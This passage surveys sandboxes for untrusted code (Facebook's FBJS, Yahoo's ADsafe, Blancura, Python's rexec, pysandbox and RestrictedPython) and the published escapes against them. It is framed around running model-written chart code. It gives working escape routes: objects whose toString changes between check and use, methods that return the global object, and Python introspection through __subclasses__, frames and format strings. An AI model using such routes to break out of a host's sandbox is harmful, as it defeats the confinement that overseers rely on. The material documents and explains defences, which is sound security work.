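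As in FBJS, the host also replaces `this` with a test that gives `null` for the global object, and adds a prefix to variable names. But it does not prefix 29 built-in names, including `Object`, `Array` and `toString`, because prefixing them would break ordinary programs that rely on them. `Math` is not among the 29, so the host would have to supply a prefixed copy for any chart code that rounds a number.

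Before any guest runs, the host replaces each of the four methods that can return the global object with a wrapper. The wrapper calls the original method and returns the result unless that result is the global object. The guest's code stays the same, so a chart can still sort its prices.

### The isolation theorem

Maffeis and colleagues proved that these measures together meet both goals, as long as *B* contains no names that JavaScript can access implicitly. A host can't use the theorem to protect properties such as `length` or `toString`, because the browser may read them even when the code doesn't mention them. JavaScript doesn't implicitly access the names the wholesaler cares about, such as `cookie` and `XMLHttpRequest`.

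`constructor` is in the implicit set, so it can't be in *B*, yet the filter and the run-time check both ban it. The ban stops guest code from naming the property, which is enough to keep that code from getting `Function`. The browser can still read `constructor` for its own purposes, so the theorem does not cover that name.

The proof follows a program one step at a time. The researchers define a good state for the remaining code and the memory. Roughly, the code contains no banned name outside the host's checks, and memory holds `eval`, `Function` and the global object only in the expected places. They show that a prepared page with any accepted, rewritten program starts in a good state, and that every good state leads to another after one or more steps without accessing a listed property. Such a program therefore never accesses a listed property, however many steps it runs.

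The three methods depend on each other. Without the filter, a guest could change `$BL` and empty the blocklist. Without the rewriting, it could assemble the name `$BL` from two strings and do the same. A guest that ran before the host installed the wrappers could save the original `sort` for later use.

The researchers checked the proof by hand and changed one rule of the language. Under the 1999 standard, the browser creates a new object by calling whatever function `Object` refers to at that moment, so a guest could replace `Object` and interfere with the object that the run-time check creates. The researchers considered this a bug in the standard and assumed that browsers always use the original function. They added that a host could get the same protection by saving the original in advance.

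Rewritten code also runs more slowly. Maffeis and colleagues report that an earlier system, BrowserShield, made common operations such as assignment about a hundred times slower. Their own method adds a check only to computed access, `this` and the four wrapped methods, so it should slow programs much less, though they give no measurements. Banning `eval` also seems to be a minor restriction, since they cite a study of web widgets in which few used it.

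### A name that changed after the check

The proof explains why the rewritten code goes to the trouble of creating an object. In March 2009 Facebook's `idx` function did something simpler, equivalent to this:

```js
($ = e2, ($ instanceof Object || $blacklist[$]) ? "bad" : $)
```

Apart from the `instanceof` test, the code saves the value in `$` and looks it up in the blocklist, which requires the browser to convert the value to text. If the name is not on the list, the code returns the original value, and the browser converts it to text again to access the property.

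For a string or a number, both conversions give the same result. But an object can have its own `toString` method, and the method can change:

```js
{
  toString: function () {
    this.toString = function () { return "caller"; };
    return "good";
  }
}
```

On the first conversion, this object returns "good", which is not on the blocklist, and replaces its own conversion method. On the second, it returns "caller", which is on the list because a function's `caller` property can give access to the function that called it. The same kind of mistake occurs in other systems when a program checks a file or value and then reads it again after an attacker has changed it.

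Facebook's developers had seen the danger and used the `instanceof` test to reject objects. JavaScript objects inherit properties from other objects, called prototypes, and `instanceof Object` checks whether an object's chain of prototypes includes the standard one. An object without a prototype fails this check, so the test treats it as a harmless value. In most browsers a guest could not obtain such an object. But in Safari scope objects had no prototype, and a guest could still obtain one by throwing and catching a function. Maffeis and colleagues escaped from FBJS by using a scope object with a changing `toString` method.

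Facebook repaired this quickly too, but changed `ref` rather than `idx` and left the double conversion in place. In Safari, `ref` now checked whether `this` was an object that the `instanceof` test would miss. Maffeis and colleagues were not satisfied, because another browser might have other prototype-less objects that a script could reach without `this`. Their own version converts the value once and returns the text it has checked, so it doesn't need to recognise objects.

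The blocklist lookup had a smaller fault that affected harmless programs. `$blacklist` was an ordinary object, so it inherited a `toString` method, and the lookup treated that name as banned. As a result, `o.toString()` worked in FBJS, but `o["toString"]()` failed with an error. The researchers suggested fixing this by setting `$blacklist.toString` to `false`.

They had just broken Facebook's FBJS twice, each time through rare features of JavaScript that a team of web developers could easily overlook. They still called it, apart from some minor problems, "a remarkably sound and efficient practical JavaScript subset". They had also found a similar attack on a research system by Phung, Sands and Chudnov, who repaired it.

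### Banning only XMLHttpRequest

A proof based on 60 pages of rules is hard for anyone else to check. *The Essence of JavaScript* (Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi, 2015), the corrected version of a 2010 paper, instead defines a small core language whose rules fit on three pages and presents a program that translates JavaScript into it. The translation makes hidden steps explicit. For example, it turns JavaScript's plus sign into a series of tests and method calls.

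They also tested the translation by running about 5,000 lines of Mozilla's JavaScript tests, both directly in three JavaScript engines and through the core language, and got the same output every time. The tests left out `eval`, which the core language does not cover. The comparison with real engines was useful evidence because Maffeis and colleagues had followed the text of the standard, and their work on FBJS showed that browsers sometimes departed from it.

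As an example, Guha and colleagues set out to ban just one property, `XMLHttpRequest`. They assumed that a program could reach it only as a property of the global object. A program is safe by their definition if it never gets to the point of reading that property. To enforce this, the host replaces every property access with a call to a function that checks the name. The obvious function looks like this in JavaScript:

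```js
function lookup(object, name) {
  if (name === "XMLHttpRequest") return undefined;
  return object[name];
}
```

To prove that such a function works, the researchers used a type checker, a program that sorts expressions into categories and rejects those that break its rules. They began with one category for safe code and no rule allowing property access, so every program the checker accepted was safe, but none could read a property. They then added a category for values that cannot be the text "XMLHttpRequest", and allowed property access when the name was in that category.

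In the core language, the checker accepted the lookup function because execution continues past the first line only if the name doesn't match the banned one. The checker puts the result of joining two strings in the general category because it can't determine what the result spells. Guest code can still assemble a name from pieces, but that name has to go through the same comparison as any other.

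The researchers then translated the JavaScript version of the function and ran the checker on the result. The checker rejected it, and the translated code showed why. Before JavaScript reads `object[name]`, it converts `name` to text, by calling its `toString` method if `name` is an object. A guest could pass an object whose method returned "XMLHttpRequest". The comparison with `===` does not convert its operands, so it would treat the object as different from the banned name. The next line would then convert the object and read the banned property.

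This attack is simpler than the one on FBJS. Facebook's check converted the value twice, so the object had to return a different result the second time. The lookup function checks the value without converting it, so the object can return the same result every time. In both cases, the browser used a different value from the one the check had examined. The lookup function is only a few lines long, and most reviewers would probably have approved it.

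Guha and colleagues repaired it by accepting only text:

```js
function safeLookup(object, name) {
  if (name === "XMLHttpRequest") return undefined;
  if (typeof name === "string") return object[name];
  return undefined;
}
```

An object now never reaches the line that would convert it, but a number doesn't either. `safeLookup(prices, 0)` returns no value, so a chart could not read the first item of a list unless the host converted numbers to text beforehand. The single conversion that Maffeis and colleagues use is more practical here because it accepts any value.

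To prove the repaired function safe, the researchers had to extend the type checker to handle the second test. They give only an outline of this proof. For the rest of JavaScript, they translated each kind of expression once, with placeholders for its parts, and checked the result. Nearly all passed. They left out `with`, a statement that makes an object's properties available as if they were variables. The checker rejected expressions such as `x[y]++`, which add one to a property, although the researchers believed them to be safe.

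### How far the proofs reach

A blocklist of property names can therefore be sound, though not for JavaScript as programmers normally write it. Maffeis and colleagues proved this for a version of the language without `eval` or `Function`, in which the host rewrites every computed property access and replaces several built-in methods before the guest code starts. The wholesaler's search for four names in the text of a widget meets none of these conditions. Maffeis and colleagues also note that a host could easily turn their blocklist into an allowlist of the properties a guest may use.

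The theorem also takes *B* as given. It guarantees that a guest will not use the listed names, but it does not help the host decide which names to list. Guha and colleagues ban one way of contacting a server, and they say that a complete solution would have to block others, such as `document.write` and `innerHTML`. The host also has to know about the other properties that browsers and its own libraries add to the page.

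Both papers concern JavaScript as the 1999 standard defined it, and later versions added new ways to read a property by name. `Reflect.get(object, name)` takes the property name as an ordinary argument, so there are no square brackets for the host to rewrite. The prefix happens to block this call, because `Reflect` is not one of the 29 exempt names and becomes `a12345_Reflect`, which doesn't exist. But `Object` is exempt, and its newer method `getOwnPropertyDescriptor` also takes a name as an argument and gives access to the property's value. A host that used the 2009 rules today would have to remove or wrap that method.

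New syntax is easier to keep out, because a parser for the 1999 language rejects it and the host can prompt the model to write older code. A host that accepts current JavaScript needs more rules. The expression `import(address)` loads and runs a file that the filter has never examined. A program can also read a computed name while assigning variables, as in `const {[name]: v} = object`, which is not one of the three forms of 2009. There are also more implicit names, since a `for...of` loop reads properties called `next`, `done` and `value`. A host might well want to ban `value`, because web pages keep what the user has typed into a box in a property of that name.

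Some additions to JavaScript do not weaken the filter. Template literals, which are text between backticks with expressions inside, join strings much as the plus sign does, and a property name built this way still goes through the check on square brackets. Newer kinds of function have their own constructors that turn text into code, but a program reaches them through `constructor`, which the filter already bans. One old route of attack no longer works, because `valueOf`, `sort`, `reverse` and `concat` now give an error when a program calls them alone.

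Facebook dropped FBJS before most of these changes could affect it. In March 2011 it stopped accepting new FBML applications and moved developers to iframes. It said this was more convenient because developers could now use the same standard HTML and JavaScript as on any other site, and it did not mention the flaws in FBJS. *Platform Updates* (Ladhani, 2012) announced that the old applications would stop working on 6 June 2012, though developers could switch them back on for one more month.

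## What tests of Yahoo's ADsafe found, 2010 to 2011

Facebook could rewrite other people's code because its own servers delivered every application, but advertising rarely works that way. A newspaper rents space on its page to an advertising network, which may rent it to another network, and so on until an advertiser buys it. In September 2009, an advertiser posing as the telephone company Vonage bought space on the New York Times site, then changed its advertisement to take over the window and urge readers to install fake antivirus software. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth begin *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* (2010) with this case. They point out that each network has to check the code it passes on, and that it is hard to confirm that someone else has rewritten a script correctly.

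ADsafe, which Douglas Crockford designed at Yahoo, checks advertisements without changing them, so every ad network can run the same check on the same code. In *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, a set of slides for the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, Crockford (2008) promised that ADsafe would not slow anything down. Three groups of researchers tested ADsafe in 2010 and 2011.

### A checker and a library

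Advertisements first have to pass JSLint, Crockford's program for finding mistakes in JavaScript, with its ADsafe option on. JSLint then rejects code that uses `eval`, `with` or `this`, or any global variable except `ADSAFE` and a few built-in ones such as `Math`. It also rejects property names on a blocklist, which includes `constructor`, `prototype`, `caller` and `valueOf`, and names that begin or end with an underscore.

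JSLint allows square-bracket access only with numbers and fixed strings. It rejects `prices[month]` because the value of `month` isn't known until the program runs, but accepts `prices[+i]` because the plus sign always produces a number. For other computed names, the programmer has to write `ADSAFE.get(prices, month)`, which checks the name at run time. JSLint would reject Program 3, which joined "fe" and "tch", both because it mentions `window` and because it joins the strings inside square brackets.

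The `ADSAFE` object belongs to a run-time library of about 1,800 lines, which lets an advertisement change its own part of the page. The library must never give the advertisement a real page element, because any element's `ownerDocument` property is the whole document, and the document's `defaultView` is the global object, which gives access to everything else. The library therefore hands out elements in wrappers called Bunches. An advertisement can call a Bunch's methods to add text or change a colour, and the library makes the change if its checks allow it. Each Bunch keeps its real elements in an ordinary property called `__nodes__`, because JavaScript had no private properties at the time, so only the ban on underscores keeps the advertisement from reading it.

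While working on their proofs, Maffeis and Taly noticed that a host page could undo ADsafe's protection by adding methods to JavaScript's built-in objects. They told Crockford, who added a rule to ADsafe's documentation forbidding hosts from adding any method that would let a guest escape. Finifter and colleagues wanted to know how many sites would have met this condition.

### Methods added by the page

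When a program calls `"Hello".indexOf("l")`, the browser finds `indexOf` on `String.prototype`, an object that all the text on the page shares. If a site's developers add a method called `shout` to that object, every piece of text on the page has it, including text that an advertisement creates. Crockford could list the dangerous properties that browsers provide on an empty page, but he could not know what each site's developers would add.

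To find these additions, Finifter and colleagues modified WebKit, the browser engine that then powered Safari and Chrome. Their version mapped the routes between objects by recording every time a script stored one object as a property of another. For each site, they first ran a test guest on an empty page. This guest created objects of most of the kinds ADsafe allows, and the browser marked those objects, and everything the guest could reach from them, as vetted. The researchers assumed these objects were safe, because otherwise ADsafe would have failed on every page.

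The browser then loaded the site itself. Whenever one of the site's scripts attached an unvetted object to a vetted one, the browser recorded a "suspicious edge", meaning a route from the guest to something ADsafe's designer had never examined.

The researchers started with the ranking company Alexa's list of the 100 most popular sites in the United States in May 2009, and left out nine adult sites and one duplicate. Of the remaining 90 sites, 53 exposed at least one new property to the guest. The researchers read the exposed functions and tried to write advertisements that passed ADsafe's check but took over the page. They succeeded on 33 sites, or 37% of those tested. This took them only hours, partly because they searched the code for telltale phrases such as `return this`.

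The researchers considered what would have happened if the sites had carried ADsafe advertisements, so these figures are not counts of real attacks. The 37% is probably too low for these sites, because the researchers may have missed some routes and a mistake in the test guest left out methods added to numbers. The average site had 16 suspicious edges, and the highest count was 72. Of the sites with 20 or more, only tagged.com withstood the researchers' attempts, and it had exposed data but no functions.

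People.com, a magazine's site, had a single suspicious edge, and that was enough. It led to a method called `right`, shown here in a shortened form:

```js
String.prototype.right = function (n) {
  var text = String(this);
  if (n > text.length) return this;
  return text.slice(text.length - n);
};
```

The method returns the last `n` characters of a piece of text, or `this`, the original text, if the text is shorter than that. But a guest can copy the method into a variable with `var f = "Hello".right` and then call `f(100)`. In that call, `this` is the global object, as it was for the two methods in Facebook's library. The global object's text form has fewer than 100 characters, so the method returns the object itself, even though the guest has not written `this`, `window` or any name on the blocklist.

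Crockford could only have put `right` on his list by guessing, because it is an ordinary word that a chart might use for a margin. Another site might have a harmless method called `right` and one called `lastChars` with the same flaw. A list of names cannot record which functions are dangerous, because that depends on what each function does.

On Twitter, the dangerous method came from Prototype, a popular code library that mainly adds methods to built-in objects. Its `evalScripts` method runs every script in a piece of text. ADsafe bans `eval`, but an advertisement could put its code in text and have `evalScripts` run it. The library's developers had not expected hostile code to call their methods. Many other prominent sites used Prototype and so had the same flaw.

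JavaScript has since gained a strict mode, in which a function called on its own does not receive the global object as `this`. Strict mode would have made `right` safe, but only if people.com had used it for its own function. Using it in the advertisement makes no difference, and `evalScripts` is dangerous either way.

Publishers could instead review their pages and remove such methods. Finifter (2010), in *Talk Notes*, thought this would not work, because a publisher who found the rules too restrictive could switch to another network, and because these flaws are subtle and can return with any update. The wholesaler is better placed because it controls both the page and the filter, but it would have to repeat the review whenever a developer updated one of the page's libraries.

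### Blancura's allowlist of properties

Finifter and colleagues proposed restricting the guest further, so that publishers would not have to change their pages. Their system, Blancura, requires every property name in a guest's code to begin with that guest's own prefix. It rejects `chart.title` but accepts `chart.BLANCURA_GUEST1_title`. A guest can therefore no longer write `"Hello".right`, and `"Hello".BLANCURA_GUEST1_right` is undefined because people.com never created a property with that name.

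This also takes away `indexOf` and every other useful method. Blancura restores the ones its designers consider safe by storing each function under a second name:

```js
String.prototype.BLANCURA_GUEST1_indexOf =
  String.prototype.indexOf;
```

Blancura is an allowlist, because the guest can use a built-in method only after someone has approved it. With ADsafe's blocklist, the guest can use a method that a site adds until someone notices and bans it. Facebook had used a similar prefix, but only for variables.

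The researchers turned ADsafe's checker into Blancura's with a patch of only 43 lines. They took the prefix from the unique ID that ADsafe already required for each advertisement, and wrote a compiler to add it so that programmers do not have to type it. The compiler leaves a program unchanged if all the prefixes are already there, so a network can check an advertisement by running the compiler and comparing the result with the original. According to the researchers, the longer names have no measurable effect on speed, unlike the run-time checks in systems such as Caja and Microsoft Web Sandbox.

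Most of the wholesaler's extra work would be preparing the data. A widget could not read `prices.march`, so the host would first have to store that figure under a prefixed name. This is a nuisance, but it would also force someone to decide which figures the widget needs.

Blancura does not cover methods that the browser calls implicitly. For instance, a guest could trigger a dangerous `toString` if the page had installed one. Of the 90 sites, only Facebook had replaced such a method, and its version was harmless. A guest can also loop through an object's properties to list their names, including other guests' prefixes.

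### Checking the library with types

Blancura still relies on ADsafe's library to handle page elements correctly. In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2011) tried to prove that the library does this. They knew that many sites broke Crockford's rule about built-in objects, but they assumed the page followed it, so any flaw they found would be in ADsafe itself.

A reviewer reading the library for flaws had a lot to check. Politz and colleagues counted about 50 calls to three kinds of safety check in its 1,800 lines, along with 40 tests of a value's type, 5 checks that used text patterns and 60 calls to browser methods for handling the page. One missing check could let guest code escape, and the reviewer would have to repeat the work after every change.

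They also had to establish what "safe" meant, because nobody had defined it precisely. After corresponding with Crockford, they settled on four properties:

- An advertisement cannot load new code, or get ADsafe to load it.
- It cannot affect the page outside its own area.
- It cannot obtain a direct reference to a page element.
- Several advertisements on the same page cannot communicate with each other.

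This group included Guha and Krishnamurthi, who had worked on the core language and the check for `XMLHttpRequest`. The researchers again translated JavaScript into the core language and used a type checker, but this time on a complete library intended for real sites.

They defined a type called Widget to describe the values a guest may have. It includes numbers, text, functions that take and return Widget values, and objects whose properties hold Widget values. Properties whose names are on the blocklist have special rules. For example, any value in an object's `__nodes__` property must be a list of real page elements, as in a Bunch. Page elements themselves and the global object are not Widget values.

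Next, the researchers gave the same description to every library function that a guest can call. Each function must accept any Widget values as arguments and return a Widget value. It cannot assume that `this` is a Bunch, because a guest can copy a method out of a Bunch and call it alone, as it could with `right`. If a function might return a page element, the type checker reports an error.

The type checker also takes the library's own tests into account. ADsafe's `later` method passes a function from the guest to the browser's `setTimeout`. Because `setTimeout` would run a string as code, the checker requires its first argument to be a function. The guest could pass anything to `later`, but the library first tests whether the value is a function, so the checker accepts the call to `setTimeout`. It handles property names similarly, by tracking which names a string could or could not be.

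Under the resulting theorem, a guest keeps the type Widget at every step if all its parts have that type and the library passes the type checker and runs first. The guest therefore never loads new code or obtains a page element. The researchers could not prove that the guest stays within its own area, because that partly depends on how JSLint checks an advertisement's HTML, which they did not model.

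Parts of the argument rest on testing or reading. Nobody had specified which programs JSLint accepts, so the researchers used sample advertisements and harmful programs of their own to test whether the Widget type matched JSLint's behaviour. They also had to rewrite parts of the library so that the type checker could analyse them.

Eleven lines remained unverified, including some in `reject_name`, the function that decides whether a name is banned. It tests the first and last characters of the name, and the type checker could not analyse individual characters. The researchers checked this function by reading it, although the rest of the library relies on it to enforce the blocklist.

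The type checker took about 20 seconds to check the library. Some of the errors it reported came from its own limitations, but others were real flaws in ADsafe.

### The flaws in ADsafe

One flaw was in JSLint, which rejected `bunch.__nodes__` but allowed the same name in quotation marks when a program created an object:

```js
{ "__nodes__": [fakeElement] }
```

A guest could use this to forge a Bunch containing a fake page element with its own `appendChild` method. To add text to the fake element, the library called that method and passed it a real part of the page, from which the guest could reach the global object. The type checker rejected this program because the `__nodes__` property did not hold real page elements. The researchers found the flaw when they saw that JSLint accepted the same program.

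When Crockford announced JSLint's ADsafe option, he promised a plate of shrimp to anyone who could get a malicious program past it without an error. After the researchers reported this flaw, he wrote, "I do believe that I owe you a plate of shrimp."

Another flaw was in the library's `style` method, which changes an element's appearance. Firefox could load a file containing scripts through a style rule, so the method rejected any value containing the letters `url`. But it did not check that the value was text. A guest could pass an object whose `toString` method returned "dummy" during the check and a web address when the browser applied the style. Facebook had made the same mistake of converting a value to text once to check it and again to use it. JSLint was meant to stop guests from defining `toString`, but the researchers did so by putting the name in quotation marks.

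Crockford fixed this with a function that accepts only text, and he added this check to 18 functions in the library. Those of the 18 that had not been exploitable could still have behaved unexpectedly without it.

ADsafe's bugs were in code meant to work around oddities of JavaScript. In *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (2014), a revised account of the work, Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi did not consider the bugs to be deep design errors.

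The type checker also found that `getStyle`, which reads an element's style, did not check the name it was given. A guest was supposed to pass a style name such as "color", but it could pass "__proto__" and receive an object shared by all the styles on the page. This alone did not let the guest escape from ADsafe, but by replacing the shared object's methods, the guest could interfere with the host page and with other advertisements. Crockford added the missing check for banned names.

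Even after this repair, two advertisements could still communicate. Crockford himself supplied an example:

```js
var list = [];
list.concat.channel = "shared data";
```

Every list on the page uses the same `concat` function, and functions can have properties. One advertisement can store a message in a property of `concat` for another to read, without using a banned name. Crockford withdrew the claim that advertisements could not communicate. The wholesaler would have the same problem if it showed two widgets on one page and wanted to hide one supplier's terms from the widget displaying another's.

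### A tool that tries every call

Another flaw came to light through a different kind of analysis, by Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011). They looked for combinations of calls that could give a guest access to a protected object, and explained the problem with a small example. Suppose a host keeps a private list called `log` and gives the guest two functions for adding to it:

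```js
var api = {
  push: function (x) { log.push(x); },
  store: function (i, x) { log[i] = x; }
};
```

Neither function returns the list. But the guest can call `store` with the name "push" instead of a number to replace the list's `push` method with a function that saves `this`. When the guest then calls `api.push()`, the browser runs that function with `this` set to the private list.

The researchers built a tool called ENCAP to find such leaks automatically. It translates each statement in a library into facts about which objects each variable and property might refer to. It then adds an imaginary guest that calls every available function with every object it can reach, and stores the results everywhere it can. From these facts, ENCAP computes everything the guest could obtain. Because it ignores the order of the statements, it may report leaks that could never happen. But the researchers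 proved that it does not miss any direct leak in code written in a restricted version of JavaScript that they defined.

ENCAP analysed ADsafe's library in 5 minutes and 27 seconds and reported that an advertisement could obtain the `document` object through two methods, `lib` and `go`. An advertisement can use `lib` to register its own small library, which ADsafe stores in a shared object under a name the advertisement chooses. Taly and colleagues found that `lib` did not check this name, so an advertisement could register a library called `__nodes__` and make the shared object look like a Bunch. The `go` method, which starts an advertisement, then passed it the shared object, which the advertisement could use to make ADsafe return a real page element.

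The attack worked in Firefox, Chrome and Safari with code that passed JSLint. Taly and colleagues proposed a single check on the name, which Yahoo adopted immediately. They then ran ENCAP on the repaired library and found no leaks, which proved that the library protects the document under their assumptions. Politz and colleagues report that their type checker also detects the original flaw. They add that Taly and colleagues used a simplified model of JSLint, and that their own more detailed model also let them find flaws in JSLint.

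Taly and colleagues proved their result for a restricted version of JavaScript that no browser at the time directly supported. One of its rules is that the built-in objects cannot change, which a host can enforce by freezing them before any other script runs. Freezing them would prevent advertisements from leaving messages on `concat` and stop people.com from adding `right` to its strings, but it would also break sites that depend on the Prototype library.

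### Incomplete lists and missing checks

ADsafe enforced its blocklist correctly on people.com, but the site had added a dangerous method, `right`, that was not on the list. The flaw in `lib` had a different cause. The dangerous name `__nodes__` was already on the list, but the library did not check for it.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. Requiring prefixes in the guest's code would not have made `getStyle` safe, because the guest passes the style's name as text, which the method never checked. A fully verified library would not have protected people.com either, because the proof applies only to pages that have not added dangerous methods.

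Crockford could add the missing checks to ADsafe himself, and every site could then use the repaired version. Politz and colleagues found it easy to recheck the library when he later added methods. But he had no control over the methods that sites added to their own pages.

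## Restricted Python and application sandboxes, 2003 to 2026

Several flaws in FBJS and ADsafe came from oddities of JavaScript, such as its old rules for `this`, which Python doesn't share. Python programs also usually run on a server, away from web pages and whatever their developers have added. If JavaScript and the browser caused the failures, restricted Python should have been more secure.

### From a price list to the rest of the program

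Suppose the wholesaler draws its charts on the server, using Python code written by the model. Before running the guest, the server gives it a list called `prices` and removes dangerous built-in functions, such as `open`, which opens files, and `__import__`, which loads modules. If the guest calls `open`, it gets an error because the name no longer refers to anything.

But Python lets a program ask any object about itself, which programmers call introspection. The list is an object, so the guest can start from there:

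```python
prices.__class__          # the class of the list: list
list.__mro__              # the class and its ancestors: (list, object)
object.__subclasses__()   # loaded classes built directly on object
```

All classes in Python 3 descend from `object`, which keeps a list of its direct subclasses. The third line usually returns more than a hundred of them, including classes from modules that the server loaded only for its own use. A function written in Python, including one defined in a class, holds a reference to its module's global variables, which it uses when it runs. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, used this step from a function to its globals to show how harm can come through "innocent-looking access". A guest that can only read a function's globals can still obtain the unrestricted `open`.

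Removing `open` from the guest's scope therefore deletes one entry in a table of names. The function stays in memory because the server needs it, and the other references to it remain too.

The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* describes a shorter route around a sandbox's restrictions. In Python 2, if a host program gave guest code one open file to read, the guest code could get the file's class and call it to open any other file.

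Python's designers can't remove introspection, since debuggers, testing tools and many libraries depend on it. They can try to hide it from untrusted code, and Python once came with two modules for this purpose.

### rexec and Bastion

The `rexec` module ran code with a reduced set of functions, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that guest code could use only some of its methods. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used `rexec` to run small programs from web pages.

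According to the Python documentation's *rexec*, the module used allowlists for library modules and for the functions of `os`, the operating system module. For built-in functions, it used a blocklist of three names: `open`, `reload` and `__import__`. The documentation says that listing the exceptions was easier because most built-in functions are harmless, and that the list would be extended to cover any dangerous ones Python gained later.

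The interpreter, the program that runs Python code, also had a restricted mode, which the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* compares to a padded cell. This mode hid a function's globals, among other attributes, so the interpreter's developers had already seen the danger that van Rossum described.

Python 2.2 then introduced a second kind of class, which let programmers extend built-in types such as lists. In December 2002 Pedroni (2002), in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, tested restricted mode on both kinds. Python blocked his change to an old-style class and reported that classes were read-only, but he could change a new-style class. He said that basically none of the checks for old-style classes existed for new-style ones.

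In the same discussion, van Rossum wrote that `rexec` was "never going to be safe". He didn't expect Python ever to change slowly enough for people to close holes faster than new code opened them. On 6 January 2003 he announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (van Rossum, 2003) that he would disable both modules because nobody had the resources to fix them. He urged anyone who used them on anonymously submitted code to stop immediately. Python 3 removed `rexec`.

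In *What attempts at security should/can Python implement?*, another Python developer, Martin v. Löwis (2003), predicted that people would misunderstand this decision. As he understood it, van Rossum had concluded that no expert had reviewed such designs and nobody would maintain them, not that they could never be secure. On that reading, `rexec` is as much evidence about neglect as about name filtering. The next attempt is better evidence about name filtering, because its author spent three years repairing it.

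### Three years of repairs to pysandbox

In 2009 a developer known as Tav published a small Python sandbox called safelite and challenged Python's core developers to break it. They soon did, but one of them, Victor Stinner, thought the idea worth pursuing and released his own version, pysandbox, in June 2010. In Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, he described its policy as an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for the attributes of objects. (An attribute is Python's counterpart of a JavaScript property.)

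In November 2013 Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, told the other core developers that he had given up. His account includes these escapes and repairs:

| Found | What the guest used | What Stinner blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after release | Ordinary operations that change a dictionary | `dict.pop()`, `del dict[key]` and similar operations |
| Just after that repair | The dictionary's `__init__` method | Access to that method |
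| 2013 | An error message from `compile` | `compile`, by default |
| 2013 | The record of function calls that Python attaches to an error | Three attributes that lead through that record |

The first two escapes worked because Python looks up built-in functions in a dictionary, and guest code that could change this dictionary could tamper with the sandbox's own functions. FBJS had the same weakness when a script could replace `ref`. Stinner would have preferred a protected dictionary, but the standard interpreter, CPython, accepted only an ordinary one.

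The `compile` function turns text into a runnable program and takes a file name for use in error messages. If the text contained a syntax error, Python opened the named file to show the faulty line. An untrusted user could therefore submit broken code, name any file on the server and read a line of it in the error message. Someone listing the functions that read files would be unlikely to include `compile`. Stinner took this flaw as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work.

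In the last escape, the guest code deliberately caused an error. When an error occurs, Python records which functions were running, and each entry links to a frame, which holds that function's variables. Each frame also links to the frame of the function that called it. Because pysandbox's trusted code had called the guest code, the guest code could follow these links back and read the trusted code's global variables.

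Stinner fixed both of the 2013 flaws but no longer believed he could find all the others. Pysandbox's security depended on CPython, whose two main source directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere could be enough to break the sandbox. The restrictions had also made pysandbox almost useless. Sandboxed code couldn't delete a dictionary entry in the usual way, and Stinner considered it impractical to use pysandbox for anything much more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He recommended using the operating system to confine the whole Python process from outside.

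Jon Ribbens (2016, *Challenge*) tried again three years later. He banned frame attributes and names that begin with an underscore, and reported that this "appears to be sufficient". Fijalkowski (2016, *Challenge*) quotes a message in which Ribbens rejected the comparison to whack-a-mole because he hadn't yet had to extend his list of names.

Ribbens's short list had survived, as he said, until Stinner (2016, *Challenge*) read the code and found a way around it. Guest code had to read attributes through a restricted function, but `update_wrapper`, a Python library function that copies attributes from one function to another, used the unrestricted one. A guest could therefore use `update_wrapper` to fetch a forbidden attribute. ADsafe's `getStyle` had similarly read whatever property an advertisement named.

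Ribbens responded to problems with library modules by permitting fewer of them. His allowlist had 23 at the time. Stinner replied that even a short list of permitted names can depend on a huge amount of code. Python's text type alone was implemented in about 20,000 lines of C, and a sandbox needs that type even to label a chart.

### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython has lasted much longer. It was developed alongside Zope, a system for building websites in Python, and its change log begins in 2004. Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* describes how this content management system, which is built on Zope, uses RestrictedPython for scripts that people add through a website's management pages.

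RestrictedPython parses the guest's code, rejects language features that it doesn't permit, and rewrites much of the rest. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* shows how ordinary operations become calls to guard functions. In simplified form:

```python
# The guest's code
x.total = x.total + x[0]

# The rewritten code
_write_(x).total = _getattr_(x, "total") + _getitem_(x, 0)
```

The host supplies the guards, which control whether the guest may read or change each value. The default version of `_getattr_` rejects any name that begins with an underscore. This rule blocks the route from `prices` to the server's functions, because `__class__`, `__mro__` and `__subclasses__` all begin with one. It will also block any special attributes that future versions of Python add with a leading underscore, whereas Crockford had to ban most of ADsafe's dangerous names one at a time.

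The maintainers also review changes to Python before they permit them. According to RestrictedPython's *Changes*, they permitted a statement of three dots, which does nothing, in May 2019. They withdrew it four months later because they had not checked its security implications, and permitted it again only in 2026. Such reviews are a practical answer to van Rossum's worry that Python changes too fast, as long as volunteers keep doing them.

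RestrictedPython's maintainers have still missed some sensitive attributes that don't begin with an underscore, including those that lead to frames. ecosyste.ms' *RestrictedPython vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via stack frame sandbox escape* describes how guest code could get a frame from a generator, a function that produces values one at a time, and follow the chain of callers to a frame outside the sandbox. The maintainers fixed this in 2023, ten years after Stinner had blocked much the same route in pysandbox.

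Another 2023 flaw involved Python's string formatting. The expression `"{0.total}".format(x)` reads the attribute `total` of `x`, but the name appears only inside a string, so RestrictedPython did not turn the access into a guard call. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/RestrictedPython package* warns that guests could use this to read anything they could reach through a chain of attributes. The default guard now blocks `format` itself.

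In 2022 RestrictedPython's maintainers permitted `except*`, a new statement for handling several errors at once. They banned it in January 2025 because of a bug in CPython. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), the interpreter could treat one type of object as another, which might let a guest bypass RestrictedPython. Better guards would not have helped, because the bug was in the interpreter.

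The most recent flaw recalls FBJS. A guest must not define its own variable called `_getattr_`, because the rewritten code would then call the guest's function instead of the host's. RestrictedPython therefore checked the names of function arguments, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains that it overlooked those that a caller can pass only by position. A guest could use such an argument to replace a guard. Version 8.3.0 fixed the flaw in August 2026. GitLab classifies it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, although the list of protected names was complete and the check missed one place where a name could appear.

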